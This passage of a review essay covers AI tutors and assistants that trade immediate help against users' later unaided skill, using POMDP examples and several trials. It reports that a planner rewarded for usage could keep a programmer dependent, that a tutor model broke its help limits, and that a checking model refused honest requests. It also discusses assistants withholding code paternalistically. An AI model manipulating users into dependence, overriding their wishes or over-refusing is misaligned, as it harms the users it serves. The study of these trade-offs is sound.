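Each later bug she handles alone makes up about 0.074 of the 0.21. Two make up 0.149 and three make up 0.223, so the hint is the better choice if she will handle at least three alone. If she will handle only one or two alone, the assistant should give her the answer.

That calculation assumes that her skill stays where today's help left it. If it instead keeps changing at the full-answer rates with every later bug, the hint's advantage shrinks by 7 percent each time, and a single hint is better than the full answer only if she handles at least one in five later bugs alone.

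A planner would also compare whole courses of help, which changes the result a great deal. If she always gets answers, her chance of having the skill settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05), or 29 percent. If she always gets hints, it settles at 95 percent. By then hints produce a working repair 93 percent of the time, almost as often as answers do, and she succeeds alone 87 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent if she always gets answers. Ignoring the early failures, hints are better if she works alone on more than about one bug in 25. An assistant that evaluated one hint at a time would count most of the added failures but little of the benefit from her improved skill.

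The choice also depends on her estimated skill. If the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0.4, a single hint is worthwhile only if she faces at least four bugs unaided. At 0.9, two are enough, because a skilled user loses little by getting a hint. This agrees with Pisan's rule of giving less help as mastery rises. But the example ignores her time, and an expert in a hurry may mind losing fifteen minutes more than a beginner would.

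The assistant also learns more about her skill from a hint than from a full answer. If the repair works after a hint, her estimated skill becomes 0.61, and if it fails, 0.26. After a full answer, the estimate is 0.39 whether or not the repair works. A POMDP accounts for this automatically, since a better estimate improves later choices of help.

### A robot tutor that plans its help

Ramachandran, Sebo and Scassellati, in *Personalized Robot Tutoring using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)*, gave such a planner to a small robot that helped nine-year-olds with long division. Its model has 32 states, which combine four levels of knowledge, two levels of engagement and four positions in the sequence of attempts at a problem. Before each attempt, the robot can do nothing or choose one of five actions:

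- ask the child to think aloud
- give a hint
- show a worked example
- lead an interactive tutorial
- offer a break for a game of tic-tac-toe

The robot then observes whether the answer is right and whether it was slow, average or fast for that child. Speed helps the robot tell low engagement from low knowledge, since a very fast wrong answer is probably a guess. One child got five breaks, each after a wrong answer. Those answers took 27 seconds on average, compared with the child's usual 68. The child was right on two of the five attempts that followed the breaks, compared with about one in ten overall. Five breaks are far too few to prove that they worked, but the planner had learned to respond differently to a lack of effort than to a lack of skill.

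The reward is positive when a child moves to a higher level of knowledge or engagement. Each action carries a penalty proportional to the time it takes, and any help before the first attempt carries a heavy penalty. The child who got 92 percent of attempts right therefore received almost no help. For a child who got 19 percent right, 19 of the 25 actions were tutorials or worked examples.

This reward gives no credit for a correct answer in itself. That suits a lesson, where nobody needs the quotient, but an assistant's reward would have to include the repair that the programmer asked for. Children in the model also never lose knowledge. A planner built on that assumption would ignore the damage that a long run of full answers might do to the programmer's existing skill.

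Ramachandran and colleagues compared the planner with a fixed policy in a trial with 28 children over five sessions. The fixed policy moved from thinking aloud towards the interactive tutorial as a child's errors continued. On average, children with the planner gained 41 percent of the marks still available after their first test, against 8 percent for children with the fixed policy. But the two groups had similar final scores, at 53 and 54 percent. The planner's group had started lower, at 30 percent against 44. That gap was not statistically significant, but part of the group's larger gain may be recovery from an unlucky first test.

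Gori and colleagues point out that every POMDP of this kind treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits, but people adapt to the assistant. A child who notices that wrong answers bring tutorials may start giving wrong answers, and a programmer may learn that one careless attempt is enough to get the finished fix. Pisan's tutor sets its limit on help without reading the student's messages, so students can't get more help by arguing, but they could still fail on purpose to lower their estimated mastery. A partially observable stochastic game, which models two decision-makers, can represent such behaviour, but its general form is too hard to solve, so designers have to simplify it.

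### How patience changes the advice

The discount factor has a large effect on what a good assistant recommends. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically in a setting where a person always has AI advice but makes the final judgement. An algorithm selects which tests a doctor should order, and the doctor interprets the results. The algorithm has accurate information about how much each test reveals. The doctor may give a test too much or too little weight, but learns the right weight by using the test.

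Let aᵢ be the true weight of test i and hᵢ the weight the doctor gives it. With independent, standardised test results, the expected squared error of the doctor's prediction is:

error = Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests used + Σ aᵢ² over the tests left out

Using a test lowers the error only if the doctor's misreading costs less than the missing information. In Noti and colleagues' example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Test 1 is the most informative but the doctor greatly overrates it:

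| Tests used | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. For a single patient, the best advice is to leave out test 1. This is still best over two patients, with a total error of 0.18 against 0.25 for using all three tests. Over three or more patients, using all three is better, because the doctor learns to read test 1 from the first patient and makes no errors after that. For an endless series of patients with discount factor δ, using all three tests is better by the formula when δ is above 0.64.

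Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. As δ rises, the algorithm recommends more informative tests, and above some value of δ it always recommends the most informative set. Faster learning by the human has the same effect because it shortens the early period of worse decisions. An algorithm with a low δ could leave the doctor permanently unable to use the best test, even though its advice was the best available for each patient considered alone.

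They also prove that at least one optimal plan recommends the same tests every time. In this model, there is no need to start with easy tests and move on to hard ones, because delaying a worthwhile lesson only delays its benefit. That wouldn't hold for skills that build on one another. For example, a programmer who doesn't yet understand locks may get nothing from a hint about where to put one. The main results also assume that the algorithm is given the doctor's beliefs and learning rate. An assistant has to estimate both, so its advice depends on the accuracy of those estimates as well as the weight it gives to future benefits.

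The doctor makes worse predictions for the first few patients so that later predictions will be better. Noti and colleagues suggest putting immediate results first in an emergency and leaving learning for when there is less time pressure. In a POMDP, the state can include the task's urgency, so that the assistant gives the programmer corrected code during a failure and a hint when time allows.

### The reward decides whom the system serves

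An assistant can also hold back help for a reason unrelated to skill. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) uses a POMDP to track the user's engagement with the AI, defined as the chance that the user follows its advice. The AI chooses only whether to give advice, and the reward depends only on whether the user's decision is correct.

Advice to a user who would have been right anyway lowers their engagement, θ, to θ(1 − η), where η sets how fast engagement changes. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it to θ + (1 − θ)η. With Steyvers and Mayer's default η of 0.3, three unneeded pieces of advice in a row lower engagement from 1 to 0.34. In an unfamiliar situation, a user who is right 30 percent of the time alone would then be right only 54 percent of the time, even if the advice is never wrong.

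The best policy is therefore to stay silent in situations the user knows well. In one simulated run of 100 decisions, 91 percent were correct under this policy, against 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. In a broader set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 87, 84 and 65 percent. When users were right at most 80 percent of the time in familiar situations, constant advice was best. Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model's assumptions on people.

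Steyvers and Mayer's AI stays silent in familiar situations, which keeps the user receptive to it. They explicitly aim to avoid actions that would lead a user to disengage or switch the AI off. A tutor that withholds answers might look much the same from outside, but the two would respond differently to an unfamiliar problem. Steyvers and Mayer's AI gives the answer, because their model includes no learning and the user will be just as unskilled next time. A system whose objective included the user's later unaided skill might give a hint instead.

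This aim is harmless enough when the reward is correct decisions and the advice is always right, since the user wants correct decisions too. But a company could use the same kind of planner and reward it for usage. In the earlier choice between an answer and a hint, suppose the programmer takes 90 percent of lost updates to the assistant when she lacks the skill and 40 percent when she has it. After the full answer, the chance that she takes the next one to the assistant is 0.392 × 0.4 + 0.608 × 0.9, or 70 percent. After the hint, it is 64 percent. A planner rewarded for usage would therefore choose the answer, and a more accurate estimate of her skill would make it better at keeping her dependent.

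The learner model and the transition model's predictions are the same in both cases. An outsider can therefore learn little about whose interests an assistant serves from the claim that it "adapts to the user's skill level". They would need to know the reward, or at least test whether users' unaided competence rises.

Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's own reward. They add that an assistant may value the long term more than the user does at the time, to offset the user's preference for quick gains. This is a reasonable argument for offering a hint to someone who asked for an answer. But an assistant could also use it to justify a lot of unwanted teaching, because it can't observe the user's reward and has to guess it.

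### If AI is always available

In the worked example, the hint is worth giving only because the programmer sometimes works alone. If she always has an assistant, the number of bugs she faces unaided is zero, and giving her the answer is always better. Someone could fairly object that people now normally do have an assistant, since assistants are cheap, available at any hour, and often better at the task than the person using them. Many people also manage perfectly well even though they can no longer do long division by hand.

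The most obvious reply is that the assistant will sometimes be down, but outages alone are probably too rare to justify repeated hints. In the example, repeated hints were worthwhile only if the programmer worked alone on at least about one bug in 25, and few services fail that often. But if an unrepaired bug does ten times as much harm when the assistant is down, perhaps because other systems are failing too, repeated hints are worthwhile even if she works alone on only one bug in 240. An assistant should therefore weight unaided tasks by how much harm failure would do, which would protect a few critical skills and let many others decline.

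People also use their skills while the AI is working, because someone has to check its output. Noti and colleagues observe that regulations and ethical principles require humans to remain accountable for consequential decisions, even where an algorithm performs better. In their example, a doctor always has the algorithm available, but the doctor's understanding still affects every prediction.

The skill's value for catching the AI's mistakes depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of the assistant's full answers are faulty, and that the programmer catches 80 percent of the faults if she has the skill and 20 percent if she lacks it. The skill then prevents three failures in every hundred bugs. One hint raises her chance of having the skill by 0.124, so it would take 57 further bugs to make up for giving the hint instead of a full answer, or six if an unnoticed fault does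 ten times the harm of a failed repair. As assistants make fewer mistakes, this reason for keeping the skill gets weaker unless the remaining mistakes are serious. Checking a repair is also a slightly different skill from writing one, so an assistant designed to support oversight should track and teach checking.

A user may also want to be able to do the work herself. She may have an interview in which she can't use AI, or she may have become a programmer because she likes solving such problems. This reply doesn't depend on predicting outages or errors, since w in the reward can stand for how much she values the ability itself. Yang's proposal lets users choose between modes that range from handing over the task to being tested without help. But this reply applies only to skills the user cares about. If she has no interest in lost updates, will never have to check a repair and can safely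 wait out an outage, the objection is right and the assistant should give her the code.

### Whether language models act on a learner's state

A planner's choice has no effect unless the assistant's replies follow it. The simplest design would put the estimate of the user's skill into the prompt and let the language model adjust its help. Borchers and Shou (2025) tested something close to this in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* In the experiment described earlier, they removed one detail at a time from prompts about 75 tutoring situations in which parents were helping their children solve equations. The five details included the knowledge components involved in the student's current step.

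Removing the knowledge components made no detectable difference to any model's replies. The only detectable change was in the replies of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters when the student's incorrect steps were removed (p = 0.035). This is weak evidence, because there were 15 tests (three models and five details) and about one in 20 would reach that level by chance. However, the procedure could miss a change smaller than the usual difference between replies to two students' situations, because it compared each change with the distance between replies drawn at random from all the episodes.

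The list of knowledge components also covered only the skills the step required, not whether the student had them. The experiment therefore did not test how a model responds to an explicit estimate, such as a 40 percent chance that the user can repair a lost update. Adak and colleagues mention another study in which tutors were told a student's proficiency but drifted away from that level over long conversations.

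Newer models can make good use of a learner's state if they are also told the prerequisites for each task. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, gave six models from September 2026 a list of the tasks a student had mastered in one of four topics on linear functions. The models had to name every task the student was now ready for, and no others. From the task descriptions alone, they got the whole set right 61 percent of the time. Asking them to work out the prerequisites first raised this only to 63 percent, while listing the prerequisites in the prompt raised it to 96 percent.

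These models were choosing tasks, whereas choosing a level of help requires a judgement about learning that a list of prerequisites doesn't provide. Steiner and Hochweber also note that ordinary code can compute the right set exactly from the same information. Code can also compute the choice between an answer and a hint exactly once the assistant has the rates, so there is little reason to leave that arithmetic to a language model.

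Training could instead build the trade-off into the model. Adak and colleagues describe simulations by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues in which tutors trained to get problems solved quickly gave away more solutions, while tutors under stricter teaching rules had fewer students finish in the short term. The choice of score matters as much here as in a POMDP. According to the subtitle of *The learner who does not learn* (2026), optimising a pedagogical metric can degrade a tutor.

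In Pisan's tutor, ordinary code sets the highest level of help, and the language model writes a reply within that limit. Instructions alone did not make the model comply. In the first test, with scripted students who pressed it for answers, about 23 percent of replies went beyond the limit, often with fragments of code. After Pisan blocked those, the model still gave answers away by naming the exact mistake in words, such as the wrong comparison sign. Pisan needed several rounds of corrections, a program that removes solution code, and a second language model that checks risky replies. With these in place, every reply in a test of about two dozen turns stayed within the limit.

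The checking model was also too strict in the first test, where it sent back 43 percent of the replies to students who were honestly asking for help. Pisan counts that as a serious failure, since students who meet too many refusals go back to an ordinary chatbot. The final version sent back none of these replies. The tests show that a tutor can keep to a chosen level of help, but Pisan has not yet measured whether students learn more from it.

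## Assistants that took learning into account, and how they performed

Few researchers have built a system that weighs the benefit of helping users now against the effect on their later skill, and then measured how well people performed without it. The tasks they studied were choosing exercise plans, driving a simulated car, learning Python and adding fractions. Most of their systems had much less information about each user than the full design would require. Improving people's unaided performance was harder than improving their performance with help.

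### Decision support trained for accuracy or for learning

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system on records of earlier users to decide when and how to help. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and chose the better of two sets of exercises for him. For each question, the system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

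The system described each situation with five variables:

- whether the user scored high or low on need for cognition, a personality measure of how willing someone is to do demanding thinking
- which of four concepts decided the question (the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety)
- whether the AI's recommendation was correct
- whether the user's accuracy on earlier questions about the same concept was above or below 60 percent
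- whether the user had done well or badly on three unaided questions at the start

Together these make 64 possible states. The running accuracy is a rough estimate of skill, but it counts answers given with AI help the same as unaided ones.

To collect data, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each, 24 of them with largely random kinds of help and nine alone. They then used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each state. The reward was:

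r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if the user later answers an unaided question on the same concept correctly. Setting λ to 0 produced a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 produced a policy for learning.

In the first experiment, 316 new people used the accuracy policy, the learning policy or a fixed policy that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. People made significantly better decisions with the accuracy policy than with the fixed one. With the accuracy policy, those with a high need for cognition got 75 percent right, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone and 59 percent for people alone. However, the accuracy policy used information that no real assistant has, namely whether the AI was wrong, and often hid the advice when it was. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

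Unaided scores were no higher with the learning policy than with always showing a recommendation. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy, but only among people with a low need for cognition. Since it did no better than always showing a recommendation, the accuracy policy could have taught these people less, rather than the learning policy teaching them more.

The second experiment had 964 participants and six policies, including one trained on both goals, one that chose help at random and one that always gave only an explanation. The accuracy policy again led to better decisions than any policy that ignored the situation. Unaided scores did not differ significantly among the six policies. In a separate comparison, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (p = 0.04), but they also followed the AI more often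 when it was wrong.

The training data contained little information about learning. Each block of unaided questions tested a concept only once, with two options, so a person who knew nothing would be right half the time by guessing. Buçinca and colleagues also doubt that any of their four kinds of help reliably taught the task. The explanations gave facts about exercises, such as that pilates improves flexibility, but didn't show how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. If none of the kinds of help a planner can choose from teaches much, a better skill estimate won't change the result.

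### Overriding only costly errors

Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) proposes "learning-compatible" support, meaning help that also lets people learn a task or keep a skill. Its algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, intervenes when a learner is about to make an expensive mistake. Srivastava and colleagues, who tested it against their own method, describe the rule in terms of this gap:

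ΔQ = Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. If the gap in Q between the expert's action and the learner's is below a threshold, the system keeps the learner's action. Above the threshold, it switches to the expert's action with a probability proportional to the gap. For example, if the threshold is 2 points and each point of loss adds 10 percentage points to the chance of replacement, the system keeps an action that loses 1 point, replaces one that loses 4 points 40 percent of the time, and always replaces one that loses 10.

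Learners can therefore make small mistakes and see what happens, while the system prevents most of the serious ones. A coding assistant using this rule might say nothing when the programmer picks a slow kind of lock, but step in if her change would freeze the whole program. The rule keeps no estimate of her skill, but help still fades as she improves because she makes fewer serious errors. However, it can't distinguish between small mistakes she could learn from and ones she has made fifty times.

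*Fake It Till You Make It* reports much better learning in several domains, including a complex flight-control task, while support remained strong. But the learners were simulated, and the method assumes that they learn by Q-learning, gradually correcting their estimate of each action's value (Q). People may not learn this way. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a student who gets a good result with help may wrongly credit their own bad input. A simulated learner can record which action took effect, but a driver may never know that the car corrected their steering. The method also needs good estimates of Q, which are available for a flight simulator but not for most of the work people bring to an assistant.

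### Proximal State Nudging

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Proximal State Nudging, tries to lead people into situations they can learn from. It gives each state a *learnability* score, φ:

φ(s) = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s without help

The method then rescales the score to between 0 and 1. The score draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. If help makes little difference in a state, the method treats that state as too easy or too hard to be worth practising.

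The planner looks a short way ahead at several possible courses of action and scores each one:

J = w₁ × (average learnability along the way) + w₂ × (task reward)

It takes the first step of the best course and then plans again. Srivastava and colleagues gave reward and learnability a weight of 0.5 each. If the usual line through a corner has a reward of 0.9 and a learnability of 0.2, it scores 0.55. A wider line with a reward of 0.7 and a learnability of 0.6 scores 0.65, so the car would guide the student onto the wider line.

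The machine also gives the student more control in states where there is more to learn. It reduces its usual share of control, α, to α(1 − φ(s)), where φ(s) is the learnability of state s. With α at 0.8, the machine keeps 60 percent of the control where learnability is 0.25 and 20 percent where it is 0.75. Having more control lets the student connect what the car does with their own steering.

Learnability measures the scaffolding effect, which is how much help improves performance at the time. Using it to choose practice assumes that people learn most where help makes the most difference. This is plausible for a car that only partly corrects a novice, because hard corners remain hard even with help. The assumption would fail for an assistant that can do the whole task. Suppose the assistant fixes 95 percent of bugs for any user, and a programmer working alone fixes 90 percent of familiar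 bugs, 50 percent of those within her reach and 5 percent of those far beyond it. The differences are 5, 45 and 90 percentage points, so the bugs far beyond her reach would get the highest learnability score. If the help were a hint that raised her success rates to 95, 85 and 10 percent, the differences would be 5, 35 and 5 points, and the bugs within her reach would score highest. Srivastava and colleagues suggest a possible extension to AI-assisted coding, where help could be a single line or a whole function. Their score would probably have to compare unaided work with the smaller kinds of help.

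The first test of the method used simulated students learning to land a spacecraft. Students trained with the method did better on their own than students trained with Stochastic Q-Bumpers, with ordinary shared control or without help. The system updated its learnability scores every 30 attempts, so the scores changed as the student improved.

### Two driving studies

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two studies with people in a driving simulator, each with 30 participants split evenly between three kinds of practice. One group used Proximal State Nudging. Another used *blended control*, in which the car takes a weighted average of the driver's input and an expert's, with 80 percent of the weight on the expert's. The third practised alone. In the racing study, everyone drove two laps unaided, two practice laps and two more unaided laps. In the parking study, everyone made two unaided attempts,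 four practice attempts and four final unaided attempts, two of them from an unfamiliar angle.

This is how Proximal State Nudging compared with the other two methods:

| Measure | Against blended control | Against practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About 5 times larger | Smaller |
| Racing: gain in similarity to an expert's driving | Larger | Larger |
| Racing: gain in smoothness | Larger | Larger |
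| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly low | Less than half as many |
| Parking: gains in time and collisions | Larger, mainly from the new angle | Larger, mainly from the new angle |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Less than 60 percent as many |

In the racing study, the only statistically significant advantage over blended control was in lap time. Practising alone improved lap times significantly more than Proximal State Nudging did, and Srivastava and colleagues had asked everyone to aim for a fast lap. They suggest that people who practised alone concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control. Many people might reasonably prefer the faster lap in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one, but having fewer collisions would matter much more in a real car.

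Each group had ten people, so all these estimates are imprecise, and one gain can be several times larger than another just because the smaller one was tiny. The final tests came straight after practice, so they don't show how long the gains last. The participants were learners, so the studies show more skill gained during assisted practice but did not test the "skill atrophy" in the paper's title.

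The studies also did not test whether tracking the individual helps. Srivastava and colleagues calculated learnability beforehand from other novices' driving, using 50 demonstrations for racing and 272 attempts by 17 people for parking. They kept it fixed because they assumed it would change little within an hour. In the racing study, the help depended on the driver's position and speed, but two drivers who matched on both would have had the same learnability score regardless of skill. In the parking study, the system chose the starting position with the highest score, so nearly everyone probably started in much the same place. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of racing, describes a car that detects when a driver has mastered one skill, such as steering, and then moves on to harder manoeuvres, a step the later studies leave out.

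Drivers who used Proximal State Nudging may also have learned more than those with blended control because they did more of the driving. Blended control always left drivers 20 percent of the control, while Proximal State Nudging left them more wherever learnability was high. Adding a group that always had half the control would have shown how much the learnability score itself contributed.

### A Python tutor that chose the next problem

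*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports the largest trial of a language-model tutor with an explicit learner model. It analyses results from 770 students at ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month Python course in 2025. Every student had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got a fixed series of practice problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

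Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing was of little use here because students' first attempts at a program were nearly all wrong and, since they could resubmit until it worked, their final attempts were nearly all right. Chung and colleagues had a language model count each student's serious attempts, ignoring typo fixes and layout changes. This count explained 14 percent of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8 percent for the raw number of submissions.

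The learner model estimates E, the number of serious attempts that a student is likely to need on an easy problem. After each problem it changes as follows:

E(next) = c + (E − c)e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

The problem's difficulty, a, ranges from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), τ is the student's learning speed, and c is the number of attempts the student would still need after a lot of practice. For a student with E at 6, c at 2 and τ at 0.3, the model predicts that E will fall to 4.8 after an easy problem and to 3.1 after a very hard one. E can never rise, so the model cannot represent forgetting.

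The system estimates τ and c with a particle filter. It keeps a set of possible students, each with their own values, and gives more weight to those whose predicted number of attempts matches the real student's. The starting weights come from earlier data, including a rating of how the student talks to the chatbot. To choose a problem, the system simulates up to ten problems ahead for each level of difficulty.

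The system gets the full reward for choosing the difficulty its designers thought right for the student's progress, and less the further its choice is from that. The reward does not measure the student's later ability. The designers set by hand the rule that turns the learner model's estimate of the student's progress into the right difficulty. Under this rule, the system should start with easy problems and move up a level when the distance between E and c has shrunk to 60, 40 and 20 percent of its original size.

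Students took the final exam on paper without any devices, and the group with chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. This is good evidence of better unaided competence, since the trial was randomised and external graders marked the exams. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung said in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students were also volunteers, many of them highly motivated.

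Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, students whose problems the algorithm chose spent about an hour practising in each module, twice as long as the others. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all the benefit to greater engagement, though they caution that their analysis can't establish the cause. Well-chosen problems may have kept students working, which would be an advantage of the system. But in that case, anything else that kept them working might have been just as effective.

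The chatbot's instructions seem to have mattered less. Chung and colleagues also randomised its teaching style, banning direct answers in every version, and found no meaningful differences in exam results. They never used their learner model to decide how much help to give, so the trial only supports using such a model to choose practice. An everyday assistant has fewer chances to choose practice, because its user brings the tasks.

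### Telling users how they use the assistant

An assistant can also let users choose their help and try to inform that choice. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer whenever someone asked for it.

After each practice problem, some participants received short feedback that a language model had written from their chat logs. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problems. It did not include advice to ask for less help. Other participants earned points for correct answers: 10 if they had used guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they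 had asked for the complete answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

| Condition | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

When the groups were combined, people who had feedback solved about 66 percent of the final problems, while people who had AI without feedback solved 60 percent. This difference and the drop in requests for full answers were both significant on the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but both would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. Points had no clear effect on either outcome. They mainly made people consult the assistant less often, whereas feedback made people less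 likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. People who had asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 70 percent of the time without feedback and 56 percent of the time with it.

The system tracked reliance but did not estimate skill. That was enough to produce useful feedback in a short session where everyone was practising the same thing. Over months of ordinary work, the feedback could become tiresome, because an expert who delegates a routine repair doesn't need to be told that she has missed some practice. A skill estimate could help the assistant decide when to show feedback. The experiment also didn't test whether people would keep reading the feedback after seeing it many times.

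### What a skill estimate adds to simple rules

A learner model is much harder to build than a simple rule, such as always giving a hint before an answer or asking for an attempt before helping. Maier and colleagues cite existing products that work this way, including ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. They also describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who practised with unrestricted AI later did worse on an exam, while students whose AI gave hints and held back full answers did not. In the fraction study, people whose assistant offered guidance first did not do significantly worse than people without AI, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate loss.

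These rules adapt to the user to some extent without storing anything. If the programmer can repair a lost update, her first attempt succeeds and she needs no help. If she can't, her failed attempt shows this when help is useful. The rules can waste time, because an expert has to attempt problems she already knows how to solve, and a complete beginner may spend ten minutes on an attempt that was never going to work. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that users find ways around such restrictions.

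In the earlier example of choosing between an answer and a hint, a single hint was worthwhile if the programmer would later face at least two to four such bugs alone, depending on her estimated skill. So an assistant that gave everyone hints on skills they would use alone at least four times would rarely go wrong, and knowing how often she works alone would be more useful than knowing her skill. That changes if her time counts too. Suppose the extra time a hint takes is as bad for her as a 30 percent lower chance of a working repair. A hint is then worthwhile at a skill of 0.1 if she will face at least seven bugs alone, but at 0.9 only if she will face at least eleven. A skill estimate is more useful when time matters more, mainly because the assistant can avoid slowing down people who already have the skill.

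Unlike a rule about the current request, an estimate can also reveal a slow decline over months, show which of forty skills most needs practice, and let the assistant use what it learned about the user in May to make a decision in October. These advantages appear only over long periods, and no trial tested them, because none lasted long enough or allowed for forgetting.

A system can combine an estimate of the user's skill with simple rules. In mastery learning, as Schmucker (2025) describes it, knowledge tracing estimates a student's proficiency, and rules written by experts then determine the activities, one skill at a time. Chung and colleagues' system divides the work in a similar way. To measure what the estimate contributes, a trial would have to keep the rules, the tasks and the kinds of help the same and vary only the system's information about the user.

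No trial described here does that. Chung and colleagues compared their algorithm with a fixed order of problems, so a simple adaptive rule such as "move up a level after two quick successes" might have produced much of the same gain. They did compare it with other adaptive methods in simulations, where their full method scored 0.94 out of 1 for choosing the right difficulty, a version that looked only one problem ahead scored 0.93, and a rule using Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.67. But the simulated students behaved exactly as the full method's learner model assumed, and its designers had also defined the right difficulty. The Bayesian rule was also handicapped because it moved up a level only when its estimate reached 0.95, and it left slow learners on easy problems throughout.

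Buçinca and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a skill estimate with real people. Their second experiment compared policies that used a rough skill estimate with always giving explanations and with choosing help at random. Unaided scores did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a large benefit in a session of about 15 minutes, but the estimate was crude and other variables also affected which help people received. The trial of the long-division tutoring robot doesn't isolate the estimate's effect either, because the robot's planner could offer breaks as well as estimate knowledge.

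Adak and colleagues list other language-model tutors that use a learner model, such as CogGen, which includes Bayesian knowledge tracing, and TutorLLM, which uses knowledge tracing to recommend material. They recommend checking that a different estimate of the learner's skill leads to different help, but this is only a first step. A stricter experiment would give two groups the same assistant. One group's help would be based on the estimate of each person's own skill, and the other's on the estimate for another, randomly chosen user. Both groups would get the same mix of hints and answers, so any difference in later unaided work would come from matching the help to the person.

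The difference might well be small. For a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, each group needs about 700 people. For a gain of 0.05, each needs about 6,300. Few schools or laboratories could recruit that many, but a company whose assistant has millions of users could, if enough of them agreed to be tested without its help.

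## Users' control over the skill estimate and its use

Someone has to set the weight w on the user's later ability, because a skill estimate doesn't show which skills are worth keeping. Several parties have a claim to set it. The user has to live with the result and knows whether she wants to be good at concurrent code. Her employer pays for her time and depends on the repair. A school can reasonably rule out finished answers, because its students enrolled to learn and will take their exams without help. The assistant's developer knows least about any one person, but it chooses the default, which applies to everyone who never changes the settings.

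### An employee who wants to learn and an employer who wants speed

Suppose the programmer wants to learn to repair lost updates, and her employer wants them repaired quickly. With the invented rates used earlier, she starts with a 40 percent chance of having the skill. After ten weekly bugs, the chance is 90 percent if she gets hints and 34 percent if she gets finished fixes. Using hints adds fifteen minutes per bug, or two and a half hours in total, and leads to about one more failed repair. Her employer bears nearly all of the extra time and the failed repair. If she changes jobs soon afterwards, she and her next employer get most of the benefit.

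Her employer may instead want the assistant to give her hints when she wants the code. She may have no interest in locks, while the employer needs a few people who can repair such bugs during an outage or check the assistant's work.

The employer and the programmer could divide the decision. The employer might allow an hour of learning time a month and rule out hints while a fault is affecting customers, and the programmer would choose which skills to spend the hour on. The hour would be enough for roughly one hint a week, which would cover the single skill in this example but not a long list.

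### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that gives a user a hint when it could supply working code is overruling an adult about her own work. It is guessing at her deadline and plans, which she knows. This is worse if she doesn't know that the assistant is withholding the code.

Asking the user what she wants removes much of the problem. After her third lost update in a month, the assistant could ask whether she wants to learn to repair them or just wants them repaired. Asking at every request would annoy her, so the assistant should remember her answer for that skill.

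Her answer can also set the weight w. In the earlier example, a single hint lowered the chance of a working repair today by 0.21 and raised her chance of fixing a later bug without help by 0.074. With the reward Q + wU, the hint is better when w is above 0.21 / 0.074, or about 2.8. Few people could choose a value like 2.8 on a slider, but she can say roughly how many such bugs she expects to face alone, and that number can serve as w. For example, she might expect to face twenty concurrency bugs alone and no date-format bugs.

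She also needs an override that lets her get the code at any time without giving a reason. People might use it so often that the setting becomes pointless. In Maier and colleagues' fraction experiment, people used such an option on only 10 to 18 percent of practice problems. But those people had come to practise, and a programmer with a deadline would presumably use it more often.

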